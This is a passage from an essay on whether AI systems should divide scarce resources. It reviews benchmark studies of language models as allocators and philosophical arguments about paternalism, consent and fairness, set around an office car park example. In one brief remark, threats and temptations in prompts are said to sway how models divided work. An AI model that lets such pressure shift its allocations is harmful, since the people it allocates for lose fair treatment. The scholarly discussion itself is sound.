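*MAD Chairs* ran the earliest of these tests in early 2025, asking five models which button each of the five players should press in each round. The paper judged that all five failed. Versions of ChatGPT and Qwen did not even get the maximum number of winners. Claude proposed a caste system. Gemini proposed a fixed rotation, which the paper faults for ignoring who was owed a turn, although many offices would accept one. DeepSeek produced a norm but could not justify it convincingly. These were small or early models, so their failures are weak evidence about their successors.

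Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, ran a larger test in which 20 models each divided tasks, which stood for paid work, among twelve recipients of very different ability. Giving the work to the most able recipients produced the best return on cost, but spreading it around was fairer. Each model's score was its return multiplied by its fairness, measured as one minus the Gini coefficient of the tasks.

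The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 30.1, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting came last with 18.0. Assigning every task at random scored 27.6, which beat 15 of the 20 models. Two simple rules beat every model. One always gave the task to whoever had received the fewest so far, breaking ties by ability, and scored 36.5. The other always chose from the recipients with the best returns so far and scored 31.2. Most models favoured efficiency even when it produced severe inequality, yet their returns were far below those of the rule that pursued efficiency alone.

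A different formula would rank the models differently, and someone who cares only about output would have no reason to multiply by equality. But the models also fell short on each standard separately. The rule that favoured high earners scored about 122 on efficiency, against 69 for the most efficient model, and the rule that favoured equality scored 0.96 on fairness, against 0.64 for the fairest model. The models had one disadvantage, because each saw only the three most recent turns of a game that ran for about a hundred. The recipients were also smaller language models rather than people, and nobody's welfare was at stake. Perhaps the most important finding for an office is that threats and temptations in the instructions changed how the models divided the work, because colleagues who learned this would soon start pressuring the allocator.

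Newer models have taken a related test, in which they judge a share instead of dividing the resources. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, put models in the position of one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and asked whether their share was acceptable or whether they would swap it for another. They compared the models' answers with those of 150 people asked the same questions. Between 55 and 67 percent of answers matched, depending on the model. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the main comparison, matched 61 percent, less than a much smaller model. People facing the same share sometimes disagreed with one another, so no model could have matched them all.

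The models were more likely than people to accept divisions in which no pirate would prefer another's share, and less likely to accept divisions that met only weaker fairness guarantees. They were also far more likely to accept swaps that were Pareto improvements, the kind of trade that the chip players kept missing. But people sometimes gave up value so that another pirate could gain, and the models almost never did.

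The way a person sets the task can greatly affect how a model divides resources. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that models' divisions did not match people's preferences. The models also failed to use money to even out an unequal split, whereas siblings might have the one who takes the house pay the others. Some models behaved very differently when they could choose from a menu of finished divisions instead of constructing their own. An office could take advantage of this by drawing up five possible rotas and asking the model to compare them.

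Other studies test models as players competing for a resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarises work in which most groups of AI agents failed to preserve a renewable resource, and stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also finds that stronger models can make the collective outcome worse when resources are limited. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-player game in which players can share the gains by taking turns. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every round, whereas people typically come to alternate. These results count against an office giving each person an AI agent to compete for a parking space. They bear less on a single system that allocates spaces for all twelve people, since it is not competing for a space itself.

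### Homes, refugees and livers

Outside the laboratory, an allocator must use incomplete records about people in different circumstances. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on records of households that had sought help with homelessness in St Louis between 2021 and 2024. The models compared households two at a time, and the researchers combined the answers into a ranking. The rankings varied between models and between runs of the same model, and every model's rankings differed from the official scores the services used. The models also predicted caseworkers' actual decisions less well than those scores did.

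The difference from human practice in the last result is not necessarily a fault. Critics say one of the official questionnaires is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs, and neither of the scores tested predicted caseworkers' decisions very well. In an earlier study that Pokharel and colleagues describe, caseworkers sometimes departed from the scores by giving intensive help to less vulnerable households, which gained more from it. A model's ranking might therefore be right even when it differs from the official one. But if the ranking changes from one run to the next, the different versions cannot all be right, and a family's place in the queue would depend on which run the office used.

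*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to check for this before anyone relies on a ranking. The first looks for circles within a single run, where a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Five households form ten possible groups of three, of which at most five can be circular. The coefficient of consistency is one minus the number of circles divided by that maximum, so a model that produces two circles scores 0.6. The second check repeats the ranking and measures how closely the results agree.

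A model can pass one check and fail the other. If it used a new random order each time and stuck to it, its answers would contain no circles, but its rankings would be worthless. On data from homelessness services and emergency departments, a Llama model did best on the first check and a Qwen model on the second, with DeepSeek often in between. Neither check can show that a ranking is good, because a model that passes both could still have the same bias every time.

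Placing refugees in cities requires a different kind of prediction. The same family may find work easily in one city and struggle in another, so a useful system has to predict how each family would do in every city it might go to, although the records show only what happened in one. Das describes 2018 work by Bansak and colleagues that took advantage of places where officials had assigned refugees at random. Random assignment helps because it separates the effect of the city from the reasons for sending someone there. If officials had always sent the most employable families to one city, that city would look better than it is.

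Even a good model of this kind only forecasts how much employment would rise under a better assignment. To test the forecast, a government would have to choose at random which families to place by algorithm and which to place in the usual way, then compare how many find work. This approach also takes employment as the aim, so a family that would rather live near relatives than find a job sooner may reasonably think it has been placed badly.

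Liver transplantation shows how much can depend on the definition of benefit. Doctors use a score to measure how severe a patient's liver disease is, and the sickest patients usually have the highest priority. Das contrasts this principle of greatest need with two others that institutions follow, which favour the person who will be best off afterwards or the person who will gain most. Suppose three patients need one liver:

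| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 15 | 7 |

Patient A has the greatest need, C would have the best outcome, and B would gain the most. If the score counts only the first five years, B's gain shrinks to three years and C's to nothing, so A also ranks first on gain. A short cutoff tends to disadvantage young patients in particular, because many of the years a transplant could give them come after the cutoff. Better predictions would not fix this, because a five-year score would leave out the later years even if the model forecast all three lives perfectly.

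Designers cannot settle how an AI should divide resources simply by asking people whom they would choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models and people differed systematically in which patients they chose to receive a kidney. But *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites studies of kidney allocation in which individuals' own choices varied widely and were unstable.

Human allocators also have a poor record. In the 1960s a Seattle committee known as the "God committee" decided who would receive scarce dialysis treatment. According to an account that Das cites, it relied heavily on judgements of social worth, which gave particular weight to economic status and reflected its members' values and biases. Almost anyone would consider a scoring system that ignored income an improvement, even if it predicted survival badly.

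### From coins to disputed aims

The games avoid most of this trouble because every player values a coin in the same way and the computer counts the coins. The researchers still had to choose what to maximise, and they chose votes in the investment game and total earnings in the flower field. In the final contest over the field, the retrained AI produced the larger surplus but the one-line rule produced more equal earnings, so which is better depends on which of those results one wants. If experiments can leave that question open in a game with four players and a known payoff, they cannot answer it for livers.

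The method of finding a rule may carry over, provided that someone has already fixed the aim. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), by members of the DeepMind team, reviews the obstacles. One is that the simulated people have to behave like real ones. In a simulation called the AI Economist, a system designed taxes for artificial workers and set marginal rates above 50 percent for everyone and as high as 80 percent for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. The flower experiments avoided that problem by copying human players closely, but this took hundreds of games. A hospital cannot run hundreds of trial allocations to see how patients respond. Imitation can also fail badly in conditions unlike those that produced the data, and a new allocation rule is likely to create such conditions.

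People may also try to manipulate the allocator. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that a learned rule may not withstand players who try to exploit it, and that the training may not withstand players who know their behaviour is shaping the rule. Something similar already happens with much simpler systems. Das mentions reports from Los Angeles of people giving false answers to get a more favourable score for homelessness services, and discusses using later audits to give people a reason to answer honestly. In the office, a colleague who learned that the system favours long commutes might give the address of a parent who lives further away.

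The review describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and notes that researchers themselves do not consider such systems ready for real-world use, especially for redistributing wealth or setting health policy. An office car park is much easier to manage because the spaces are all alike, the people sharing them know one another, and a mistake only means a longer walk for someone. Premise 2 is probably true there if AI is judged on whether it gives people fairer turns than the monthly argument does, but a lottery with rotation would do that too.

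## Is overriding people's division paternalism or protection of others?

A lottery or an AI system could give the four junior colleagues turns in the car park, but the office would probably have to impose either one on the eight who park there now. The rota is meant mainly to benefit the junior colleagues, so opponents would mostly be wrong to call it paternalism, as they are likely to do. Paternalism overrides a person's choice for that person's own good.

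People who say AI should step in may justify this in any of three ways. The first is coordination, where everyone already wants a better division but can't bring it about by acting separately. The second is paternalism, where people are dividing things in a way that is bad for them, so the AI overrides them for their own good. The third is protection, a claim of justice, where the present division wrongs some people and the AI acts for them against the others.

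In the button game, whether overriding the players' division is for their own good depends on how they already divide the money. When five players press four buttons at random, each earns about $3.16 a round on average, so all of them would benefit from turn-taking, which pays each player $6. But if the group has already settled into caste, switching to turn-taking cuts each of the three winners from $10 a round to $6, and nobody could honestly tell them that the change is for their own good. The two losers would gain $12 a round between them, which is exactly what the winners would lose, so compensating the winners in full would leave the losers with nothing again.

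### Coordination

In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill discussed exceptions to the rule that government should leave people to manage their own affairs, including cases where people need help coordinating. In his example, factory workers would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten, because their wages would hardly fall if everyone did it. But a worker who goes home after nine hours while the rest stay for ten loses either the job or a tenth of the pay. A general agreement to stop at nine doesn't solve the problem, because once most workers earn the old day's wage for nine hours, anyone who works a tenth hour earns an extra hour's pay. Mill thought so many would take the extra money that everyone would return to ten hours, earning no more than before. A law could prevent this by assuring each worker that the others will go home too.

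Such a law carries out the workers' own judgement of what is good for them. Mill did not recommend it, and would have preferred a custom of short hours if it could survive while leaving people free to work longer. The justification therefore applies only to people who already believe the arrangement is good for them, and it permits compulsion only where the arrangement would collapse without it. Hausman believes Mill would have accepted achieving collective goods as a ground for coercion, alongside protecting other people.

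*Paternalism by and towards Groups* (Grill, 2018) describes three people standing in a ring, each eager to hit the next one round. Someone who holds all three apart saves each of them from a punch, but each benefits only from the restraint on somebody else. Grill concludes that this isn't paternalism, even if all three object. The nine-hour law works in the same way. Each worker, even one who wants to work a tenth hour, loses the chance of extra pay, but the limit on everyone else makes up for it. Grill makes an exception for people committed to self-reliance. A colleague who wants to fight her own battles over parking, and objects to anyone protecting her from the others, can fairly complain of paternalism.

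Ending the collisions in the button game doesn't require a law. As *MAD Chairs* points out, a turn-taker who is due to win can only do worse by pressing a different button, and one who is due to lose will lose either way. Nobody gains in that round by ignoring the recommended move, so displaying the moves may be enough. The flower field in the DeepMind experiments was more like Mill's factory, because each player earned more by keeping flowers that the group needed back. The need for coordination might justify binding people there, but it justifies little more than advice in the button game.

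Players who all want to stop colliding may disagree about how to do it. Anyone confident of finishing in the top three would prefer caste, at $10 a round, to turn-taking, at $6. An AI system that chose turn-taking for them would end the collisions, as everyone wanted, but it would also override the preference of those confident players.

### Paternalism towards some and not others

Overriding people's division is paternalism only if the division is bad for the people who insist on it. Two colleagues who both want desks by the window, and know they could both have them, might still choose the middle of the room. An AI system that moved them to the window for their own good would override an informed choice, which is hard paternalism. Sunstein separates "internalities", the harms people impose on their future selves, from externalities, the harms they impose on others. The colleagues' choice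 involves internalities, but most quarrels over scarce things involve externalities, because whatever one person takes is no longer available to anyone else.

Turn-taking might protect the winners of a caste system in the long run. *Journalism about game theory could advance AI safety quickly*, a post about the button game, warns that where people build caste systems, AI could displace them at the top. But this protection would be expensive at $4 a round, and the danger arises only where AI systems compete for the places. An AI system that allocates parking, for example, doesn't need a space itself.

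A single measure can be paternalistic towards some people and not towards others. Grill recommends asking, for each person affected, whether the measure interferes with them, whether it does so for their benefit, and whether they object. If someone removes the cigarettes from a shared home to protect a habitual smoker, a housemate who enjoys an occasional cigarette also loses out, but the removal is not for that housemate's benefit.

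In the car park case, a compulsory rota isn't paternalistic towards the eight seniors, who lose parking under it, or towards a junior colleague who welcomes it. Suppose another junior believes in seniority, expects to benefit from it in ten years, and asks the office to keep the old arrangement. If the office overrules her because she would be better off with a space now, it treats her paternalistically, even though the same rota protects the three other juniors.

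Whoever installs the system may have several reasons for doing so. A manager might want both to spare the seniors a wasted morning and to give the juniors their turns. Hausman mentions a possible test for such mixed cases, under which a policy is paternalistic only if it would have gone ahead even without any non-paternalistic reason for it. If the manager would have let the seniors go on wasting their mornings as long as no junior was losing out, the rota counts as protection of the juniors, not paternalism.

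### When is losing out a harm?

Classifying the rota as protection of others does not by itself justify it. Dworkin pointed out in a 1972 essay that Mill's "one very simple principle" is really at least two: preventing harm to others is sometimes enough to justify compulsion, and a person's own good never is. The word "sometimes" matters here because almost every way of dividing scarce things leaves somebody with less.

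Mill held that people who lose out in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination have no right to be spared that disappointment, even though the winners benefit from it. He thought society should interfere only if the winners used fraud, treachery or force. On this view, a colleague who gets the last parking space by arriving at seven in the morning wrongs nobody, even if the others have to walk a long way.

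The juniors have a better case than a failed examination candidate if the employer provides the car park for all the staff. Each of the twelve colleagues might be entitled to some of the parking before the monthly argument begins, whereas nobody is entitled to a place in a profession before competing for it. If so, the seniors are taking something that partly belongs to the juniors. But establishing that entitlement requires a theory of fair shares, which the harm principle doesn't contain. A company that openly offered the spaces as a reward for long service could reply that the juniors had lost nothing that was theirs.

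The seniors' sincere belief that seniority is fair does not settle whether it is. Mill observed that where one class is dominant, much of a country's morality comes from that class's interests and its sense of superiority. People who have parked by the door for fifteen years benefit from the seniority rule, so they are perhaps the last who should judge whether long service earns those spaces.

They can't claim that the car park is their own affair, either. Mill thought that a group may settle by mutual agreement whatever concerns only its members, and saw no difficulty as long as they all continue to agree. Twelve members of a club could give the best spaces to the oldest if they all agreed, but in the office at least some of the people affected by the arrangement don't agree to it.

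Mill went further and called trade "a social act", which society may in principle regulate. He defended free trade mainly because restrictions fail to produce the results people want from them, and he said this argument was separate from the principle of individual liberty. If dividing a shared car park is also a social act, the objection to an AI system has to be that it would do the job badly or cause some other damage. Mill gave two such reasons for leaving people alone even where they affect others: they may act better at their own discretion than under any control society could exert, and trying to control them may cause worse evils than it prevents. Both reasons depend on evidence about the particular controller. The evidence on language models as allocators gives the seniors some support, but it would not support them against a simple rota.

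### The four prices of autonomy

So far the argument has been about people who do badly under a division that others defend. Advocates of AI coordination also count the cost of individuals refusing to follow it. They distinguish four "prices of autonomy":

- the benefit of advice, which a group goes without for as long as it divides things unaided;
- the damage to people who don't follow the advice, as more of the others do;
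- the price of one's own autonomy, which a person pays by deciding alone;
- the price of others' autonomy, which the followers pay because somebody else decides alone.

The button game can quantify all four. Suppose four players follow an AI system's recommendations and the fifth may refuse. The table shows average winnings per round.

| Fifth player | The other four | Fifth player wins | Each of the four wins | Total |
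|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | Take turns with the fifth | $6.00 | $6.00 | $30.00 |
| Presses at random | Always leave one button free | $2.50 | $3.75 | $17.50 |
| Presses at random | Cover all four buttons | $0 | $7.50 | $30.00 |
| Always presses the same button | Leave that button to the fifth | $10.00 | $5.00 | $30.00 |

In the second row, two of the four followers have a button each and the other two share one. The fifth player picks the free button a quarter of the time, and half the time picks a button where a follower would otherwise have won. This happens because strict turn-taking always gives the next turn to the player who has won least. The followers therefore leave a button free in every round, and the fifth player usually misses it.

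If the group was playing at random, advice benefits each player by about $2.84 a round. If it had a caste system, in which the same players keep losing, advice adds nothing to the group's total, but delaying it deprives each of the two losers of $6 a round and benefits the winners. An office that puts off a decision about AI for another year therefore leaves its juniors to bear the losses from the delay.

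When the other players start to coordinate by following the advice, a person who doesn't follow it earns less, even without changing how they play. A player who keeps pressing at random drops from $3.16 a round to $2.50 if the followers leave one button free, and to nothing if they cover all four.

Refusing to follow the AI costs a player nothing when nobody else follows it, because if the other four press at random, every button is equally good. Once all four follow it, a player who refuses and presses at random makes $3.50 a round less than by joining, or $6 less if the followers cover every button. The last person to sign up may therefore do so because refusing has become too expensive, so signing up is poor evidence that the person approves of the system. However, a player who always presses the same button, and whom the others accommodate, makes $4 a round more by refusing than by joining.

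How much a player's refusal to take turns costs the followers depends on how they respond. Compared with universal turn-taking, each follower loses $2.25 a round by keeping a button free for a random player and $1 by giving way to a stubborn one. But if the followers cover all four buttons, each gains $1.50 from the fifth player's refusal. They then have no financial reason to forbid it and might even prefer it.

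### Does refusing to join harm anyone?

Where the followers do lose money, they have an incentive to make everybody join. Mill's principle allows them to do so only if the person who refuses harms them, rather than just failing to benefit them, and that depends on the starting point. A follower who keeps a button free for a fifth player who presses at random earns $3.75 a round, which is less than the $6 that everyone could have had but more than the $3.16 that everyone earned before the AI arrived. Compared with life before the AI, the fifth player has made nobody worse off. But if all five have taken turns for years and have come to rely on it, a player who suddenly starts pressing at random takes away something the others had.

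Mill accepted that people can harm others by doing nothing, but he thought compelling them in such cases required much more caution. As a rule, people should answer for harm they do, but they should answer for harm they fail to prevent only in exceptional cases that are clear and grave enough. He also thought society could compel people to bear a fair share of the common defence, or of other joint work necessary to the society that protects them. An advocate of compulsory AI coordination might cite this to justify coordinating the electricity supply in a shortage, but it would be a stretch to cite it for dividing eight parking spaces.

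The stubborn player in the last row of the table is closer to doing harm. That player wins every round because the other four keep out of the way and share the remaining three buttons. The office equivalent is a colleague who ignores the rota and parks in the same space every morning, even when it is someone else's turn. The office may reasonably stop this because the colleague is taking other people's turns, which would be just as good a reason if the rota had been drawn at random. A colleague who rejects the AI on principle and takes the bus harms nobody and leaves a space free.

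The same is true in traffic, where drivers commonly have to divide limited space when two lanes merge into one. A driver who cuts in without looking endangers people whether or not an AI system advised waiting. A driver who ignores the advice but merges safely causes others a small delay at most.

People who follow the AI sometimes harm others. When four players cover all the buttons, the fifth is worse off than before anybody used the AI. If the four are simply better at the game and play openly, Mill's remarks about examinations suggest that the fifth has no complaint. But the coalition of four against one, which *MAD Chairs* calls "gaslighting", also damages the victim's reputation. A member who would have lost anyway presses the button reserved for the victim, who then loses constantly and seems unable to learn the system. Turn-takers outside the coalition may then shut the victim out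 too, because reserving places for players who seem unable to learn would waste those places. Winning by making someone else look incompetent is arguably closer to fraud than to doing well in an examination. In an office, the AI system's records could wrongly suggest that a colleague who never gets a space doesn't need one.

### When most people accept the AI and some refuse

Groups rarely split neatly into players who follow and players who don't, because many allocations have to cover everyone. If eight of the twelve colleagues vote to let an AI system assign the parking, the majority imposes the allocation on the four who voted against it, but this isn't obviously paternalism.

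In the 1980s the philosophers Richard Arneson, Joel Feinberg and Gerald Dworkin gave much the same answer to questions of this kind. If an authority makes a rule for the sake of the majority who want it, the rule is not paternalistic, though it may be unfair to the minority who are bound by it against their will. Dworkin's example was adding fluoride to drinking water. If a town does this because most residents want better teeth, the people who object get fluoride only because the town can't easily supply them with different water, not because it wants to improve their teeth.

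Grill had already criticised this answer in an earlier paper, *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009). The answer depends on the policy-maker's motive, which may matter more for judging the policy-maker than for judging whether the policy is justified; people can introduce a good policy to further their careers or to win a bet. It also assumes that a policy has a single purpose, when a conscientious policy-maker would give due weight to both sides. Most seriously, it overlooks that the minority lose options against their will. If a majority devoted to healthy living imposed a strict regime on everyone, the others would lose freedom whether or not the regime was paternalistic.

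Winning a vote doesn't secure the consent of the people who voted against. Doctors can't treat a patient who refuses just because the rest of the ward voted for the treatment. Grill nevertheless assumes, as many liberals do, that a group can sometimes count as having consented even when a few of its members have not, and asks what conditions must be met for this.

Two of the paper's examples show that a large majority isn't enough to establish a group's consent. In a Spartan barracks, 81 percent of the warriors welcome a ban on loitering in the courtyard because they like its spirit, although they would hardly notice it. The other 19 percent find the training almost unbearable and get through it only by talking together there in the afternoons. In Athens, 81 percent are close to despair for lack of conversation and badly want the army to build a courtyard. The other 19 percent object, but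 they would lose only a slightly shorter walk to the fields. Although the votes are identical, it is much easier to say that the Athenians have consented as a group than that the Spartans have.

The vote in the car park could resemble either case. If the AI would save the eight a few minutes a month, while the four depend on swapping spaces at short notice to collect their children, the office has little right to treat the result as consent. If the eight could finally plan their mornings, and the four rarely drive and just dislike the idea of a machine deciding, the case for binding the four is far stronger, though it would rest on the benefit to the eight and not on the four's own good.

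A majority can also be paternalistic. Imagine an office where nine people cycle and three drive. The cyclists vote to have an AI system assign the parking because they think the drivers would be happier if they stopped arguing. The cyclists give up nothing, and they restrict three unwilling people for those people's own good. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* argues that adding more voters like these does not make it more reasonable to treat the group as having agreed.

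Writing a voting rule that reflects this is hard. Suppose a group can ban gambling among its members if at least 70 percent want the ban for their own sake. Of 24 members, 20 are addicted and want it for themselves, two hardly ever gamble and support it to help the others, and two love gambling and object. The ban passes because 83 percent want it for their own sake. If five more people join who hardly gamble and support the ban to help others, that figure drops to 69 percent and the ban fails, even though all the new members support it. If four keen gamblers who object join instead, the figure is 71 percent and the ban still passes.

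Grill proposes comparing the people who want the ban for their own sake with only those who object, so that the five helpful newcomers no longer count against it. But counting people still doesn't distinguish Sparta from Athens, so Grill argues that the rule must also give some weight to what each side stands to gain or lose. Grill admits that if the rule counts everyone's gains and losses in full, who consented no longer matters directly, and "group consent" just means that the gains outweigh the losses. An AI system that estimated gains and losses well could then declare, without asking anybody, that the office had consented. Grill notes that people may lose more from a restriction when they object to it, so objections would still affect the total. But the four colleagues who voted no would have no power to refuse the result.

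## Who decides what counts as a better division?

Adding up gains and losses identifies the best division only for someone who already thinks that the largest total is best. Suppose Ann and Ben share a machine that runs for twelve hours a week. Each hour adds 3 to Ann's welfare and 1 to Ben's, on a scale that both of them accept. Three reasonable aims lead to three different divisions:

| Aim | Ann's hours | Ben's hours | Ann gains | Ben gains | Total |
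|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 12 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Equal hours | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal welfare | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

None of these divisions is a Pareto improvement on another, because switching between them always takes hours from somebody. Pareto efficiency only rules out waste. If Ann and Ben each ran the machine for five hours and left it idle for two, they would gain 15 and 5, and equal hours would be better for both. Equal hours is envy-free, meaning neither would rather have the other's share. Under equal welfare, Ann would envy Ben, since swapping her three hours for his nine would triple her gain.

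Payments narrow the dispute but don't end it. Suppose the gains are in pounds. Starting from equal hours, Ann could buy Ben's six hours for any price between £6 and £18, and both would gain. Giving her the machine is then the efficient choice, but they still have to agree on a price, which is another dispute about fairness. Ann may also be willing to pay more only because she is richer, so the gains in pounds may be a misleading measure of who benefits more.

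Using a formula that combines several aims doesn't avoid the choice either. Shi and colleagues scored language models by multiplying return by one minus the Gini coefficient, and the same formula can be applied to the machine by using total gain as the return. If the coefficient measures inequality in hours, the three divisions score 18, 24 and 13.5, so the equal division of hours scores highest. If it measures inequality in gains, all three score exactly 18.

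Premise 1, that people persistently divide resources worse than they could, is therefore too easy to establish if a critic can choose the standard after seeing the division. If Ann and Ben split the hours equally, an economist can point out that they lose a third of the available surplus, and an egalitarian that Ann gains three times as much as Ben. Each of the three divisions is suboptimal by the other two standards. The premise needs a standard fixed in advance and a reason why Ann and Ben should be judged by it. Idle hours are the easy case because they count as a loss by all three standards.

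Hosseini (2023) argues in *The Fairness Fair* that human judgement should help set the standard, and that people should be able to verify that a division is fair. An equal split of hours is easy to verify because anyone can count them, whereas nobody can see that an hour is worth 3 to Ann.

### Mistakes and values

The people in the chip-trading game had the same difficulty, because they could count one another's chips but couldn't see what the chips were worth to each player. Whether their habit of swapping one chip for one chip was a mistake depends on what they wanted. Suppose a blue chip is worth 45 cents to its owner and 95 cents to a buyer, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. Swapping one for one gains the owner 5 cents and the buyer 45. This is a mistake if a player wants equal gains, but not if the player wants a rule that both sides can check, even though following the rule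 loses some surplus.

Players reported different aims when Qian and colleagues asked about their strategy. Maximising profit came up in 112 responses and collaboration in 56, with some mentioning both. One player wrote of aiming "to be fair and reasonable". Players who wanted profit but missed chances to earn more were failing by their own standard, unless they rightly expected others to reject lopsided offers. Players also reported no more mental effort with four colours of chip than with two, which suggests that many relied on a simple rule of thumb. The study does not separate the effects of social norms from those of limited reasoning.

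*Choose Your Agent* defends the even swaps more strongly, arguing that they are signals that establish trust and invite reciprocity, not "inefficient failures." That is plausible for colleagues who will trade again next month, but less so for the players in the experiment, who were strangers and met for one session under names like Bear and Bird. They may have been following a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

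Advice can help tell a mistake from a value, because people who have made a mistake should want to correct it when they see something better. In the same experiment, only 30.5 percent of players changed a proposal after hearing from the AI coach, and players kept their first decision to accept or reject an offer 96 percent of the time. They may have believed in even swaps, but hurried players who distrusted the AI would have behaved the same way. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, the AI took about ten of those to reply, and nobody had told them how well it played.

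Han and colleagues come closer to a clean test. In one version of their pirate scenarios, people could see what the relevant shares were worth to the other pirates as well as to themselves. They could therefore identify swaps that left both sides at least as well off, but they made one in fewer than half the cases where it was available. Every model did so in more than 80 percent. Hidden values cannot explain why people passed up these swaps, and it is hard to think of a principle that would. Many were probably oversights, though people may look more carefully when the treasure is real.

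Anyone who wants to correct a division as a mistake should be able to name the aim it defeats, and the people involved should recognise that aim as their own. This test would allow correcting the division between the two colleagues who both want window desks but settle for the middle of the room. It would rule out overriding a responder who knowingly turns down $2 out of $10 to punish a mean offer, because the refusal achieves what the responder wanted.

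### What a central allocator can know

Even if everyone agrees on the aim, the allocator still needs accurate figures for any division other than equal hours. The other two divisions depend on knowing that an hour is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and both have reason to misreport what they gain. If the aim is equal welfare and Ann claims to gain only 1 an hour, she gets six hours instead of three and doubles her real gain. If the aim is the largest total, Ben can get all the machine's hours by claiming to gain 4.

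The economist Friedrich Hayek made a broader objection of this kind to central planning in 1945. He argued, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), that the knowledge needed to allocate resources well is scattered among many people. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, and some is hard to put into words, so no planner could collect it all in time to use it.

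Critics of paternalism have raised this objection against experts who would correct individual choices. Blumenthal's *Expert Paternalism* traces their argument to Mill, who thought that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong in general or wrong for a particular person. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer extends the criticism to what he calls technological paternalism. He argues that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, and much less well under real uncertainty. They may therefore be better suited to a weekly machine rota, which is fairly stable, than to dividing a dead parent's belongings, which a family does only once.

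A more radical objection is that people may have no single true set of preferences for the expert to find. Thaler and Sunstein equated people's welfare with what they would choose given "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of self-control". Brännmark (2018), in *Regulating Compensatory Paternalism*, draws on the economist Robert Sugden to doubt that these conditions would reveal such a set. In experiments, people choose A over B when asked one way and B over A when asked another, even where the difference ought not to matter. Forming settled preferences takes time and energy, so people do it for the choices they often face and improvise the rest.

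One of Brännmark's examples is a Jehovah's Witness who accepts a life-saving blood transfusion when she is alone with her doctor and refuses it when the elders are in the room. Perhaps she reveals her true preference in private, or perhaps the elders help her overcome a fear she wants to overcome. She may also have no true preference. The philosopher Sarah Conly replies that such uncertainty mostly concerns means, while welfare depends on ends. Brännmark answers that people have often not decided whether they want something as a means or as an end.

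So if Ben has never used the machine, even unlimited data about him may not reveal what an hour is worth to him, and asking him may partly create the answer. This is a problem for both an AI allocator and Mill, because Ben cannot know a preference better than others do if it doesn't exist. Brännmark uses these findings to support some paternalist policies.

Blumenthal defends experts on different grounds, arguing that people often misjudge what they will want and that outsiders can judge better, especially when emotions run high. For example, people overestimate the likelihood of terrorism and nuclear accidents, and an expert with statistics and no personal stake can correct them. He thinks the essential question is whether the outsider's view of a person's good is sufficiently better than the person's own flawed view. His examples are strongest where the expert knows a probability, and they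 give much less reason to think that an expert knows how much an hour at the machine means to Ben.

AI might close that gap. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that it weakens Hayek's objection in two ways, by turning local knowledge into records that can travel and by processing far more of it than any human planner could. They model a head office and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. While knowledge of neighbourhood tastes stays in the managers' heads, the surplus is larger if the managers control the cafés, because control gives them more reason to invest in learning those tastes. Once AI can move the knowledge to head office, central control produces a larger surplus whenever

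λ > 1 + 3α

λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated return that the manager could achieve alone. If α is one half, a multiplier above 2.5 is enough for central control to do better, though it can also do better with a smaller one. With *N* similar cafés, of which head office can keep track of *K*, the right-hand side becomes (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). For ten cafés and the same α, a multiplier above about 3.2 is enough if head office can keep track of five, and one above about 1.6 is enough if it can keep track of all ten. Greater processing power at head office therefore favours central control.

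The shift of decisions to computers began before modern AI. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that rare situations and unusual preferences remain hard for machines to learn, and that people may want humans to keep some decisions anyway, but they expect the machines' disadvantage to shrink.

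This reply to Hayek works well for cafés, where the owner has already chosen the aim. The model also has a set aim, since it ranks arrangements by their surplus. An AI system that learned exactly how much the machine is worth to Ann and Ben could fill in the table of three divisions, but it would still need a reason to choose one division over the others.

### The values language models apply

A language model that allocates resources has to apply some standard, even if nobody has given it one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared models with people on choices between two patients who need the same kidney. When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90 percent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. The models and people differed when the choice involved a trade-off. People generally put age ahead of drinking habits, but might still choose an older patient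 over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless, and a Llama model always chose the lighter drinker. In cases designed to divide opinion, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had been waiting.

The models were also much more uniform than people. Across 14 comparisons, 17.31 percent of people's choices went against the majority, while the figure for each model was between 0.24 and 6.19 percent. When a coin flip was offered as a third option, people chose it far more often than the models did. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the study compares many people with repeated answers from a single model, and one careful doctor might be just as consistent. But the uniformity would still matter at a hospital that relied on one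 model. Where reasonable people are almost evenly split, the same kind of patient would lose almost every time, while a coin flip would give both kinds a chance.

Training on human decisions reduced the gap, raising one Qwen model's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 58 to 77 percent. Models could also learn to flip coins, but in over 60 percent of the cases where they did, the person had made a definite choice.

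Hosseini and Khanna found a difference over equality. In one of their problems, three people share three items and 5 units of money, and value the items as follows:

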